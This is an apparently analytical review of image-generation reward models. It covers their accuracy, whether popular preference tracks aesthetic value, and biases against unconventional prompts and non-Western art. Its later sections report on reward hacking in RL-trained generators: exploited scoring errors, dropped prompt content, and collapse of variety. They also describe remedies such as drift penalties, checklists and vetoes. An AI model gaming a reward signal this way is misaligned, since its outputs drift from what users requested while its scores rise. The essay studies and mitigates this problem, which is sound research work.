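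Even with the generator's weights frozen, the small network predicted 72.3% of HPDv3's choices, more than PickScore or HPSv2. Training the 8-billion-parameter generator's weights as well raised this to 77.6%. Size mattered here too, since the 2.5-billion-parameter version reached 71.5% after full training.

DiT-Reward was trained on the same mixture of votes as HPSv3, so the difference in their accuracy mostly reflects the type of network. DiT-Reward leads by 0.7 points on HPDv3, by 0.2 on both HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB, and by 1.6 on Pick-a-Pic if we use Yang and colleagues' retest of HPSv3. Generator features evidently work as a basis for a reward model, but these gains are small and all four datasets contributed to its training. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on votes about later generators or test whether a reward model built from Stable Diffusion 3.5 scores images from its own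 family too highly. Such a bias would be a particular problem when comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a newer rival.

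## Popular preference and aesthetic value

Even a reward model that predicted every vote correctly, on images from any generator, would show only which images people choose. Concluding that a high-scoring image is aesthetically better takes four premises:

1. The reward model correctly predicts which of two images most annotators would choose.
2. Annotators choose the image they enjoy looking at more.
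3. The annotators' liking is typical of the people whose liking matters.
4. If most of those people like one image better than another, it is the aesthetically better image.

Votes and ratings can test the first three premises, and each holds only partly. The models are less accurate on some newer images, votes also reflect prompt adherence and technical quality, and no dataset draws its annotators at random from the public.

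Question wording also affects the second premise. Pombo and colleagues point out that people who judge beauty may report their own feelings or guess how the art world would rate a picture. To measure feelings, they asked, "How much beauty do you feel from this image right now?" HPDv2's annotators had instructions to consider both personal and universal appeal, so their votes may mix liking with guesses about other people's standards.

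More votes can't establish the fourth premise, because it says what makes an image good.

### Hume, Kant and the view that there is only liking

The philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling, but he thought some people's feelings were better evidence than others'. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he defined that standard as the joint verdict of good judges, who have sound sense, delicate perception, practice, experience in comparing works and freedom from prejudice.

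Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men call a wine good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. A vote would have gone against the two men, even though they were right. On Hume's view, a majority vote among annotators doesn't establish which image is better unless the annotators are good judges. He also allows for some blameless disagreement, since people of different ages and temperaments favour different authors.

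Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), separates what is beautiful from what is merely agreeable. Someone who finds a wine pleasant need not expect others to agree, but someone who calls a picture beautiful demands that everyone else find it beautiful too, although no rule can prove that it is. Because this is a claim about how people ought to respond, a poll can neither confirm nor refute it. Kant adds that a hundred voices praising a poem can't make a person judge it beautiful if that person doesn't find it so. Pleasure in the beautiful must also be disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting to own or use the thing, so voting for a picture because it would make a good phone background isn't a judgment of beauty.

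Other people hold that "this image is good" means only that the speaker enjoys it. This view doesn't support the fourth premise either, though it seems to suit reward models best. If six people each like image X better than image Y by 1 point, and four each like Y better by 5 points, X wins the vote but Y gives more enjoyment in total. X is then better for six people and Y for four, and calling either image better overall requires a rule for combining their likings. The Borda count behind pooled Bradley-Terry scores is one such rule, but its convenience for fitting votes doesn't justify it as a measure of value.

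### Whether familiarity or quality drives liking

People also tend to like a picture more as they see it more often, an example of what psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) studied this effect with 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. One picture in each pair was from the painter Gustave Caillebotte's collection or was his own work, and the other was a similar picture by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

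Adults tended to prefer the picture that appeared in more books, whether or not they recognised it. That alone could mean publishers reproduce better pictures more often, but children's preferences didn't follow the number of reproductions. For example, Cézanne's *The Hanged Man's House* appeared 165 times and his view of a farmyard at Auvers 30 times. In one study, 65% of adults preferred *The Hanged Man's House*, compared with 28% of children in a later study.

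In the last of his six studies, Cutting briefly showed the pictures to psychology students during their course, and showed the lesser-known ones four times as often. These students chose the lesser-known pictures more often than students without that exposure did. The size of the change varied widely between pairs. Caillebotte's well-known painting of three men scraping a floor won 77% of choices against his lesser-known version in the first study, but 41% in the last. In Bradley-Terry terms, its score went from 1.21 above the other picture's to 0.36 below. For the two Cézannes, the share barely moved, from 65% to 63%. Different students took part in the two studies, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

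Cutting concludes that exposure helps maintain a canon, the set of works a culture esteems. He assumes that the works in it deserve their place, but thinks that many outside it are equally deserving. However, all the pictures he used are by accomplished painters, so repeated viewing may have helped students notice real merits.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work critics have called kitsch. More than 100 University of Leeds students took part. During classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. After repeated exposure, students liked the Kinkades less, but their liking for the Millais paintings didn't fall. In the University of Leeds' *Does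 increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, goes further and says that students came to like the Millais paintings more.

The result favours Hume over the view that there is only familiarity and liking. If practice improves judgement, repeated viewing should lower people's opinion of bad pictures but not of good ones. But one painter of each kind is a very small sample, and the two differ in many ways besides quality. The researchers also dropped Armen Eloyan, a possible "bad" artist, from their follow-up experiments because they had started to like his paintings. Choosing pictures this way makes the follow-ups more likely to support the theory.

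A first impression is a poor guide to how much people will like a picture later. Annotators usually compare images they have never seen before, and some decide in little more than a second. An image with saturated colours and a glossy finish might win that comparison but become tiresome on a wall. Researchers could test this by showing people the same generated images repeatedly over several weeks and checking whether the high-scoring ones are still preferred.

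### Experts and lay viewers

Hume's approach depends on recognising good judges, and Caillebotte's collection shows how hard that can be. Caillebotte left at least 73 pictures to the French state when he died in 1894. The painter Jean-Léon Gérôme, who was influential in the official art world, reportedly called them filth. The state eventually took 38 of them, and many now count among the central works of Impressionism.

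Hume could reply that Gérôme was prejudiced and therefore not a good judge. That is plausible, but much easier to say now than in 1894. Hume's other test is lasting admiration. Cutting's results complicate this test, because admired pictures appear in more books and people tend to like pictures they have seen before.

Expert and popular taste can disagree in the other direction too. Kinkade's paintings sold in large numbers despite critics' disapproval. Art training doesn't produce unanimity either. In a study by Specker and colleagues, art history students agreed with one another no more than psychology students did.

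Among the large preference datasets, HPDv3 comes closest to Hume's method, because Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators who matched a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass this test about 0.6% of the time, so it is good at removing careless annotators. Someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of such pairs would pass 24% of the time, and someone who agrees on 80% would pass 63%. The test therefore also favours people who share the panel's taste. It doesn't test for the practice or freedom from prejudice that would make them good judges of an unfamiliar style.

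### Whether generators should share our taste

The philosopher Alice Helliwell argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024) that we might not want AI to be fully aligned with human values in aesthetics. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues' summary in *Position* (2026), she raises concerns about creativity and supports a moderate version of value alignment proposed by Martin Peterson.

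The Impressionists illustrate why creativity matters. A generator tuned to the taste of Gérôme's circle would have learned to avoid Impressionism, and users would have had fewer chances to acquire a taste for it. New votes can correct a reward model after taste has changed, but a generator trained on the old votes is less likely to produce the images that might change it.

This doesn't mean a generator should ignore what people like. Most departures from popular taste are probably bad pictures, and someone who wants a birthday card doesn't need artistic innovation. The argument is strongest when a user asks for something unconventional.

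### Prompts for dark, blurred and unsettling images

Guo and colleagues tested how reward models handle such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 12 of the qualities that VisionReward scores, such as lighting, colour, clarity and emotion. For each caption, a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote a second prompt describing an image at the "bad" end of two to four of these qualities. One prompt describes a dim street where a faded red bus is barely visible and the mood is lonely and anxious.

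An image generator then made one picture from the plain caption and one from the unconventional prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B decided which picture fitted the unconventional prompt better, and the researchers removed ties. Each reward model received the unconventional prompt and both pictures, and its choice counted as correct if it matched Qwen's.

For the bus, HPSv3 gave 14.56 to the picture made from the plain caption and 11.89 to the dark picture requested in the prompt. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies that 94% of people would choose the conventional picture. The table gives the results for all pairs. It also includes GPT-5-Chat, another vision-language model, and BLIP and CLIP without preference training.

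| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% | – |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |

The untuned networks did best, so the prompts can't have been too complicated for a small model to follow. HPSv3 did worse than chance, which suggests it usually favoured the prettier picture regardless of the prompt. In a separate test, it had the strongest bias against negative emotions.

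PickScore did far better than HPSv3, so preference training doesn't always have such a large effect. The two most accurate reward models, PickScore and the original HPS, were trained on choices people made among images for their own prompts. HPSv2 was trained on choices by contractors who were told to put attractiveness above prompt match. This may explain part of the gap, although the models differ in other ways and HPSv3's training data includes votes from Pick-a-Pic.

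### How far to trust the test

In most pairs the unconventional picture was the right answer, because the generator had made it from that prompt. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 ignores correct rejections) imply that this was true of roughly 90% to 93% of pairs, although BLIP's figures don't fit the calculation. High accuracy here doesn't prove that a model understood the prompt, because a program that always picked the unconventional picture would score at least 90%, about the same as CLIP, without analyzing the prompt or the pictures.

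AUROC, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, is the chance that a model gives the unconventional picture a larger score advantage in a random pair where that picture is right than in one where it is wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The gap between HPSv3 and PickScore shrinks from 47 points of accuracy to 33 points of AUROC, while the gap between PickScore and CLIP grows from 6 to 10. But if there was one pair for each prompt, the conventional picture was right in fewer than 30 pairs. Each AUROC would then have a standard error of about 0.05, so the order of the middle models is uncertain, though HPSv3 would still be about two standard errors below 0.5.

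The answer key has weaknesses too. Qwen3-VL-235B both wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, so its judgements may have favoured pictures that matched its own interpretation of the prompts. GPT-5-Chat's judgements differed from Qwen's on about 15% of pairs, partly because the researchers counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as choices of the conventional picture. However, people's judgements matched Qwen's well, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so errors in the key are unlikely to explain HPSv3's result.

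The test also measures only prompt adherence. Nobody asked people which picture they preferred, and many might have chosen the bright bus even after reading the prompt. HPSv3 could be right about popular preference in the same pairs where it was wrong about the user's request. Guo and colleagues accept this and object to the training objective itself, saying that the models' behaviour reflects that objective and isn't a technical failure.

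### Scores for real artworks

Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset covering many styles and genres. On average, the artworks scored well below generated images, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL·E mini. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while images that Google's Nano Banana generated from the ordinary captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98.

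The reward models didn't always give low scores to the same artworks. A flower study by Renoir scored 8.44 on HPSv3, about 1.2 standard deviations below Nano Banana's average. On HPSv2, it was about 3 standard deviations below.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because reward models are trained mainly on generated images and photographs, and a reproduction of an old painting is outside that domain. *The Scream* and the Nano Banana images also have different prompts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. A better test would pair each painting with a generated image of the same subject and compare the scores with the choices of experts and the public.

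Guo and colleagues reply that the cause of the low scores doesn't matter, because low rewards will discourage generators from producing these styles anyway, but that depends on the prompt. If a user asks for a street "in the style of Munch" and every candidate image has that style, a penalty on the style lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect which images training favours. If the prompt names no style, the candidates may differ in style, and training will favour the ones that score higher.

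### A comparison with a predictor trained on ratings

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which helped select Stable Diffusion's training images, shows a similar pattern, although it learned from ratings rather than preference pairs. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. The table shows selected results.

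| Images | Median score | Number scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 7.09 | 214 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 170 of 170 |
| All cityscapes | 5.97 | 2,151 of 4,602 |
| All landscapes | 5.87 | 4,637 of 13,358 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 65 of 762 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 6 of 107 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 20 of 479 |
| All abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted atmospheric Paris street scenes. Few art historians would place them above Picasso, but many people might prefer to hang one of their pictures in the living room. Low scores for abstract art could also accurately predict average ratings, since high ratings from people who like it and low ratings from people who don't offset each other.

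Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Of the 3,284 that scored 6 or more, about 97% came from five departments: Asian Art, Photographs, European Paintings, the American Wing, and Drawings and Prints. None of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. The researchers interpret this pattern as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but they acknowledge that the predictor's tendency to score flat, figurative pictures higher may explain part of it. That tendency probably explains a large part, since about 21% of European paintings scored 6 or more, compared with 0.03% of European sculpture and decorative arts, a lower share than for Islamic art.

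Taylor and colleagues trace the ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Skill at judging photographs, which many of the photographers may have had, doesn't qualify someone to judge a carved mask. They also found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while images with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Filtering at that threshold affects both the subjects and the styles a generator learns from. Similarly, Magid and colleagues found that raising some reward scores changes who appears in an image.

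A predictor trained on ratings is narrow in the same way, so the Bradley-Terry formula can't be the only cause of the narrowness. Pooling the judgements of a particular group produces a narrow standard with either method. Ratings do have the advantage of a common scale, which allows comparisons between images with different subjects.

### The case for a popular default

When a prompt doesn't specify a style, the generator still has to choose one, and a style that most users like is a sensible default. A reward model trained to predict general preference is also working as intended when it ranks a sharp, bright image above a murky one. Guo and colleagues agree that a default may follow general preference, but they object when it overrides an explicit request.

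Guo and colleagues dispute the view that generators are right to avoid blurred or badly lit images because such images are defective. They argue that only one of their 12 qualities, clarity, could count as technical, and that photographers use blur deliberately to suggest motion or mood. They compare a generator that will not blur an image to photo-editing software without a blur tool.

Their tests suggest that a generator can produce images with popular appeal by default and still follow unusual requests. Nano Banana's images for ordinary captions had a high average HPSv3 score of 12.1. When the prompt asked for something unconventional, the average fell by 9.4 points, as it should if the generator follows the request. All images were scored against the ordinary caption, so the drop measures how far they moved away from conventional appeal.

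By contrast, the fall was only 1.1 points for DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained to raise HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For FLUX.1-dev itself, it was 3.2 points. For about 64% of prompts, DanceFlux's second picture fitted the unconventional request no better than its first. Training on a preference score doesn't always have this effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore made pictures with higher HPSv3 scores, but it did not follow the unconventional prompts significantly less often (p = 0.57).

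### Training on one taste instead of an average

In July 2025, the company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator tuned to its own team's taste to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the team's reasoning. Lettering, anatomy and prompt adherence have a right answer, so large and varied data helps. For aesthetics, the team considers mixing tastes almost counterproductive. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a generator tuned to both will satisfy neither.

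When people have only two tastes, their votes may not favour a compromise. Suppose 60% of people rank a fashion photograph first, a blend of the two styles second and a minimalist drawing last, while the other 40% have the reverse order. The photograph, the majority's favourite, beats each alternative with 60% of the vote.

Krea's argument is stronger when there are many tastes. Suppose five equally large groups each have a different favourite style, but all rank the same bland image second. The bland image beats each favourite in 80% of votes, because only the group that prefers that favourite votes for it. The bland image therefore gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, although nobody likes it best. In this way, pooled votes can produce an inoffensive house style that few people would choose for themselves.

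Some evidence suggests that Krea's approach worked. In Guo and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1 Krea followed unconventional prompts better than the other FLUX versions, with a 4.4-point fall in HPSv3 score. But Krea started from a less heavily tuned base model, so the narrow taste may not explain the result. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* compares Krea's and OpenAI's pictures, generated from descriptions of three photographs, and finds OpenAI's more correct but Krea's more appealing. That is the judgement of one viewer who knew which generator had made each picture.

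A coherent taste isn't necessarily a good one, and Hume would still ask what qualifies Krea's team to judge. Users who dislike Krea's taste are no better off than they were with a model tuned to average preferences, unless they can switch to a generator with a different taste. Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service.

Its successor, Krea 2, aims for many styles instead of one. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, objects that aesthetic filters can reject an image for intentional blur, and the team uses such filters only to remove extremely poor images. They still train the generator with a general aesthetic reward, alongside separate rewards for prompt adherence, lettering and freedom from defects. The aesthetic reward comes from a vision-language model fine-tuned on preference data, including votes from in-house annotators who know the generator's strengths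 and quirks. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 is among the top ten text-to-image generators on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so offering a wider range of styles need not make a generator unpopular.

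## What happens when a generator is trained to raise the score

A score that predicts votes well can still be a poor training target. Accuracy tests use existing images, but training can push a generator towards any image that scores highly, including images that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

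### Why the highest scores overstate quality

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. This score ranks two random images correctly 75% of the time, which would be respectable for a reward model.

If we make 16 images and keep the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 and the winner scores about 2.5 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of this lead, and the winning image is only about 1.25 better than an average one. With 100 images, the gain in score is 3.5 and the gain in quality is 1.8.

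With normal errors, half of the gain is always real, however many images the developer chooses from. Errors do more harm when their distribution has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common. Suppose one image in 100 has an oily sheen that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its quality. A batch of 16 contains such an image 15% of the time, and that image almost always scores highest, so the average real gain falls from 1.25 to 1.07. A batch of 100 contains one 63% of the time, and the average real gain falls from 1.8 to 0.8, which is less than the gain from a batch of 16.

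If the sheen also lowers quality by 3, the highest-scoring of 100 images is on average 1.1 lower in quality than a random image, even though its score is almost 8 points higher. The sheen would barely affect the result of an accuracy test, because it appears in only 2% of random pairs.

### Training and the penalty for drift

Training can exploit such errors more thoroughly than selection does. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each round starts from the generator the last one changed, so a feature that raises the score can become common even if it was rare at first.

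Many developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(new generator, original generator)

The KL divergence measures how much the new generator's distribution of images differs from the original's. It is the average, over images the new generator makes, of the log ratio of each image's new probability to its original one. Ideally, training multiplies each image's probability by a factor proportional to exp(s/β), as described earlier.

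In the harmless sheen example, training with a β of 1 raises average quality by 1, but it also raises the share of images with the sheen from 1% to 99.6%. With a β of 5, that share rises to just 7%, but quality improves by only 0.2. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is a real improvement or an exploited error, so it limits both.

### Training on five million votes

Ban and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Arena, ran the most informative test so far. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million Arena votes, then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. In each of 150 rounds, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The training method, DiffusionNFT, moves the generator towards its higher-scoring images and away from its lower-scoring ones. They also used a small drift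 penalty.

Every 30 rounds, the researchers compared the trained generator with the original on 1,000 other Arena prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-5.4 served as a second judge.

When FLUX.2-dev was trained on the Arena score alone, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original model according to Gemini, and 41.7% according to GPT-5.4. Ideogram-4, a stronger generator, won 26.6% and 28.5% against its own original, although its training also rewarded correct lettering. Training with PickScore as the only preference reward didn't clearly beat the original generators either. FLUX.2-dev won 46.1% and 51.7%, and Ideogram-4 won 33.4% and 40.3%.

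FLUX.2-dev lost mainly on prompt adherence. It won fewer than half of the comparisons on this criterion, and its share kept falling as training went on, while on aesthetics it matched or beat the original model. It added generic decoration and left out things specified in the prompt. Ban and colleagues point out that with a single score, better looks can make up for missing content. The weak prompt understanding of many reward models makes this easier.

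These win rates come from two AI judges, which differed by up to 9 points on the same checkpoint. The exact level of quality is therefore uncertain, but neither judge found a clear improvement in any of the four runs.

### Checklists and vetoes

Ban and colleagues then added rubric rewards. A language model turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. For a colouring page that should include tiny skulls, one question is whether there are skulls and another is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the answer to the second is automatically "no". A vision-language model answers the questions about each image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

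A second checklist covers things the prompt didn't request, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It applies only to the 31% of prompts that a language model classed as strict, because a short prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. When it applied to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail, and its win rate fell from 64.2% to 60.5%.

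| Reward used to train FLUX.2-dev | Wins against the original, Gemini | Wins against the original, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Prompt checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus the check for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on the prompt checklist alone gave worse results than training on the Arena score alone. The images had washed-out detail and lost requested styles and scenery, so a generator can overoptimise a rubric as well. Training on both rewards together beat the original generator, probably because each reward penalises shortcuts that the other allows.

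The researchers examined 205 failures of the generator in the fourth row and found two recurring faults. It added unrequested garbled text, for instance on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism, even when prompted for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. They built a detector for each fault. The text detector needs only one image, while the photorealism detector compares the image with the original generator's version, because excessive realism is hard to judge from a single image.

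A detected fault vetoes an image's preference reward if that reward is above average. An image with no detected faults gets no bonus, because a bonus would let the generator raise its score by satisfying the detectors. The win rate was 63.5% with vetoes but only 52.6% when images were rewarded for passing the checks.

Vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator failed on. The version without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts, and the version with vetoes clearly lost on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two versions' weight changes produced the best generator. For Ideogram-4, the two checklists alone raised the win rates to 55.3% and 62.3%, and the researchers saw no clear exploits that would call for vetoes.

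Detectors work only for faults that someone has noticed. Checklists have a similar limit, since it is much easier to write a question about the number of boats than about whether the composition is graceful. For aesthetics, training still has to rely mostly on the preference score.

### Human votes on the trained generators

The final FLUX.2-dev also went onto the public Arena leaderboard, where it scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original. A gain of 69 Elo points means it would win about 60% of votes against the original. If the published margins (±13 and ±14) are 95% intervals, the gain is probably between 50 and 88 points. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, which means it would win about 53% of votes against its original version, and overtook every other open model on the leaderboard.

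These results are much better evidence than the AI judges' verdicts, but they show only that the method pleases Arena's visitors. The leaderboard draws on the same voters as the reward model, and the training prompts also came from Arena users. Other people may have different tastes. Ban and colleagues also report no live votes for the generators trained on preference scores alone, so the AI judges' verdicts are the only evidence that those generators got no better. The version of FLUX.2-dev without vetoes had already reached 1,190, which is too close to 1,202 to show that vetoes and averaging helped.

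More votes improved the reward model as a training target. The researchers repeated the training with checklists, using versions of the reward model that had seen different numbers of votes:

| Votes seen by the reward model | Wins against the original, Gemini |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first 100,000 votes produced most of the gain. With checklists, a reward model trained on 10,000 votes did at least as well as the full model did without checklists. Each result comes from a single training run, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the small gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes could be due to chance.

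### Why stronger generators have more to lose

Training on a preference score has often worked well for weaker generators. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the 2022 generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the much stronger FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained small and large versions of the generator Janus-Pro on a Human Preference Score and used GPT-4o to rate the images' realism.

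| Generator | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GenEval (prompt adherence) | 42.1% | 52.1% |
| FLUX | GenEval (prompt adherence) | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion parameters | Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion parameters | Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

In both studies, the weaker generator improved on a measure outside its training and the stronger one got worse. A likely explanation is that a weak generator has many faults that both people and the reward model dislike, so fixing them raises both the score and quality. A strong generator has fewer such faults, so more of any further gain in score has to come from the reward model's errors. Ideogram-4's poor result fits this pattern, although four generators and two measures are not enough to establish it.

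The errors are often visible. Xue and colleagues describe the images from HPS training as "oily". Hong and colleagues found oversaturated colours, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested reward models on 202 pairs in which only one image had such a defect. HPS gave the clean image the higher score 53% of the time, ImageReward 68% and the aesthetic predictor only 42%. If a score barely distinguishes a sound tennis racket from a warped one, training on that score will do little to correct the warping.

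To correct this, the researchers built a detector from about 200 labelled images. They kept the vision-language model fixed and used an automatic procedure to improve the wording of the question the model answers. The detector preferred the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the HPS reward raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism from 0.47 to 0.66, but its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The researchers attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings share some of the reward model's bias towards saturated images.

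Using the score to steer a generator without retraining it has similar risks. Ouyang and colleagues guided a diffusion model as it made each image, using PickScore's gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Weak guidance made no visible difference, and strong guidance produced artefacts. They attribute the artefacts to the irregular way the score responds to small changes in an image.

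### Loss of variety

A generator can also exploit a score by making the same kind of good image every time. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each image separately, so an image doesn't lose points for closely resembling the last one. Without a drift penalty, a generator gets the highest average score by producing only the top-scoring image for each prompt.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its PickScore. Without a penalty, other automatic measures of image quality held steady or improved, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost identical pictures.

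In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity. They used DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPSv2.1 score, then compared the results with the original generator on 3,200 prompts asking for specific faces, artistic styles, layouts or photographic tones.

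| Measure | Original | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with CLIP added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| GenEval | 66.3% | 52.2% | 51.7% | 63.6% |
| Range of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Range of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Range of tones | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.316 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.276 |

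Flow-GRPO reached the highest score and lost three quarters of the range of styles. Because the prompts explicitly ask for differences, this loss is also a failure to follow instructions, similar to the one Guo and colleagues found in DanceFlux, which often ignored requests for unconventional images. Average PickScore stayed between 0.239 and 0.241 throughout, so a developer using it as an independent check would not have noticed the loss of range.

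*GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes reward hacking of PickScore as "relatively minor", but that may be because it checks quality with a combination of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which all score images one at a time. The result is some evidence that images keep their quality after training on PickScore, but it doesn't show whether they stay varied.

### How well drift penalties work

A drift penalty preserved variety in Liu and colleagues' experiment and lowered the final score only slightly. PickScore rose from 21.72 before training to 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it, although training with the penalty took longer. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein, trained on several rewards at once. A moderate penalty reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPSv2 without lowering any reward at the end of training.

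Xue and colleagues, however, saw little difference in performance without a penalty and left it out by default. Their generator's GenEval score fell when they trained on HPS alone, which suggests that leaving out the penalty was a mistake in that case, although they didn't test whether including it would have prevented the fall.

The trade-off can be worse when training is limited. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to pass GenEval's checks. Without a penalty, GenEval accuracy reached 95%, but the average HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 6.73, and a measure of variety between images for the same prompt fell from 21.8 to 15.6. With a uniform penalty, HPSv3 was 10.17 and variety was 21.7, but GenEval accuracy reached only 81%.

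Their alternative applies the penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the training reward than on two other scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The method also updates the reference generator from time to time and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest of their group. It reached 95% on GenEval, with an HPSv3 score of 9.27 and a variety score of 25.0, which is higher than the original generator's. However, the experiments rewarded correct objects and lettering, not a preference score. If the training reward were PickScore, the two other scores might have the same errors, and the method would then fail to flag the affected images.

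He and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy. GRPO normally divides the score differences within a group by their spread, the step that Pref-GRPO replaces with pairwise win rates. Leaving out the division reduced the damage, but quality still ended up below the original model's.

### Combining or correcting scores

Averaging several scores helps if their errors are independent. In the worked example with normal errors, half of the gain from selection was real. Averaging four such scores cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25, so 80% of the gain is real. But if all four reward the oily sheen, averaging won't remove that bias. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP and learned from votes on images from the same period, so they probably share many errors.

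Adding CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, to the HPSv2.1 reward has had mixed results. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, it raised FLUX's GenEval accuracy from 56.1% with HPSv2.1 alone to 68.7%, above the original model's 65.9%. Chen and colleagues used the same method and rewards, but adding CLIP raised accuracy only from 52.2% to 58.1%, still well below the original model's.

Ban and colleagues tested a larger combination of rewards, the recipe published with DiffusionNFT. It uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP together and adds GenEval and lettering checks in some stages. The resulting FLUX.2-dev won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original model when Gemini was the judge and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 was, a worse result than training on either preference score alone.

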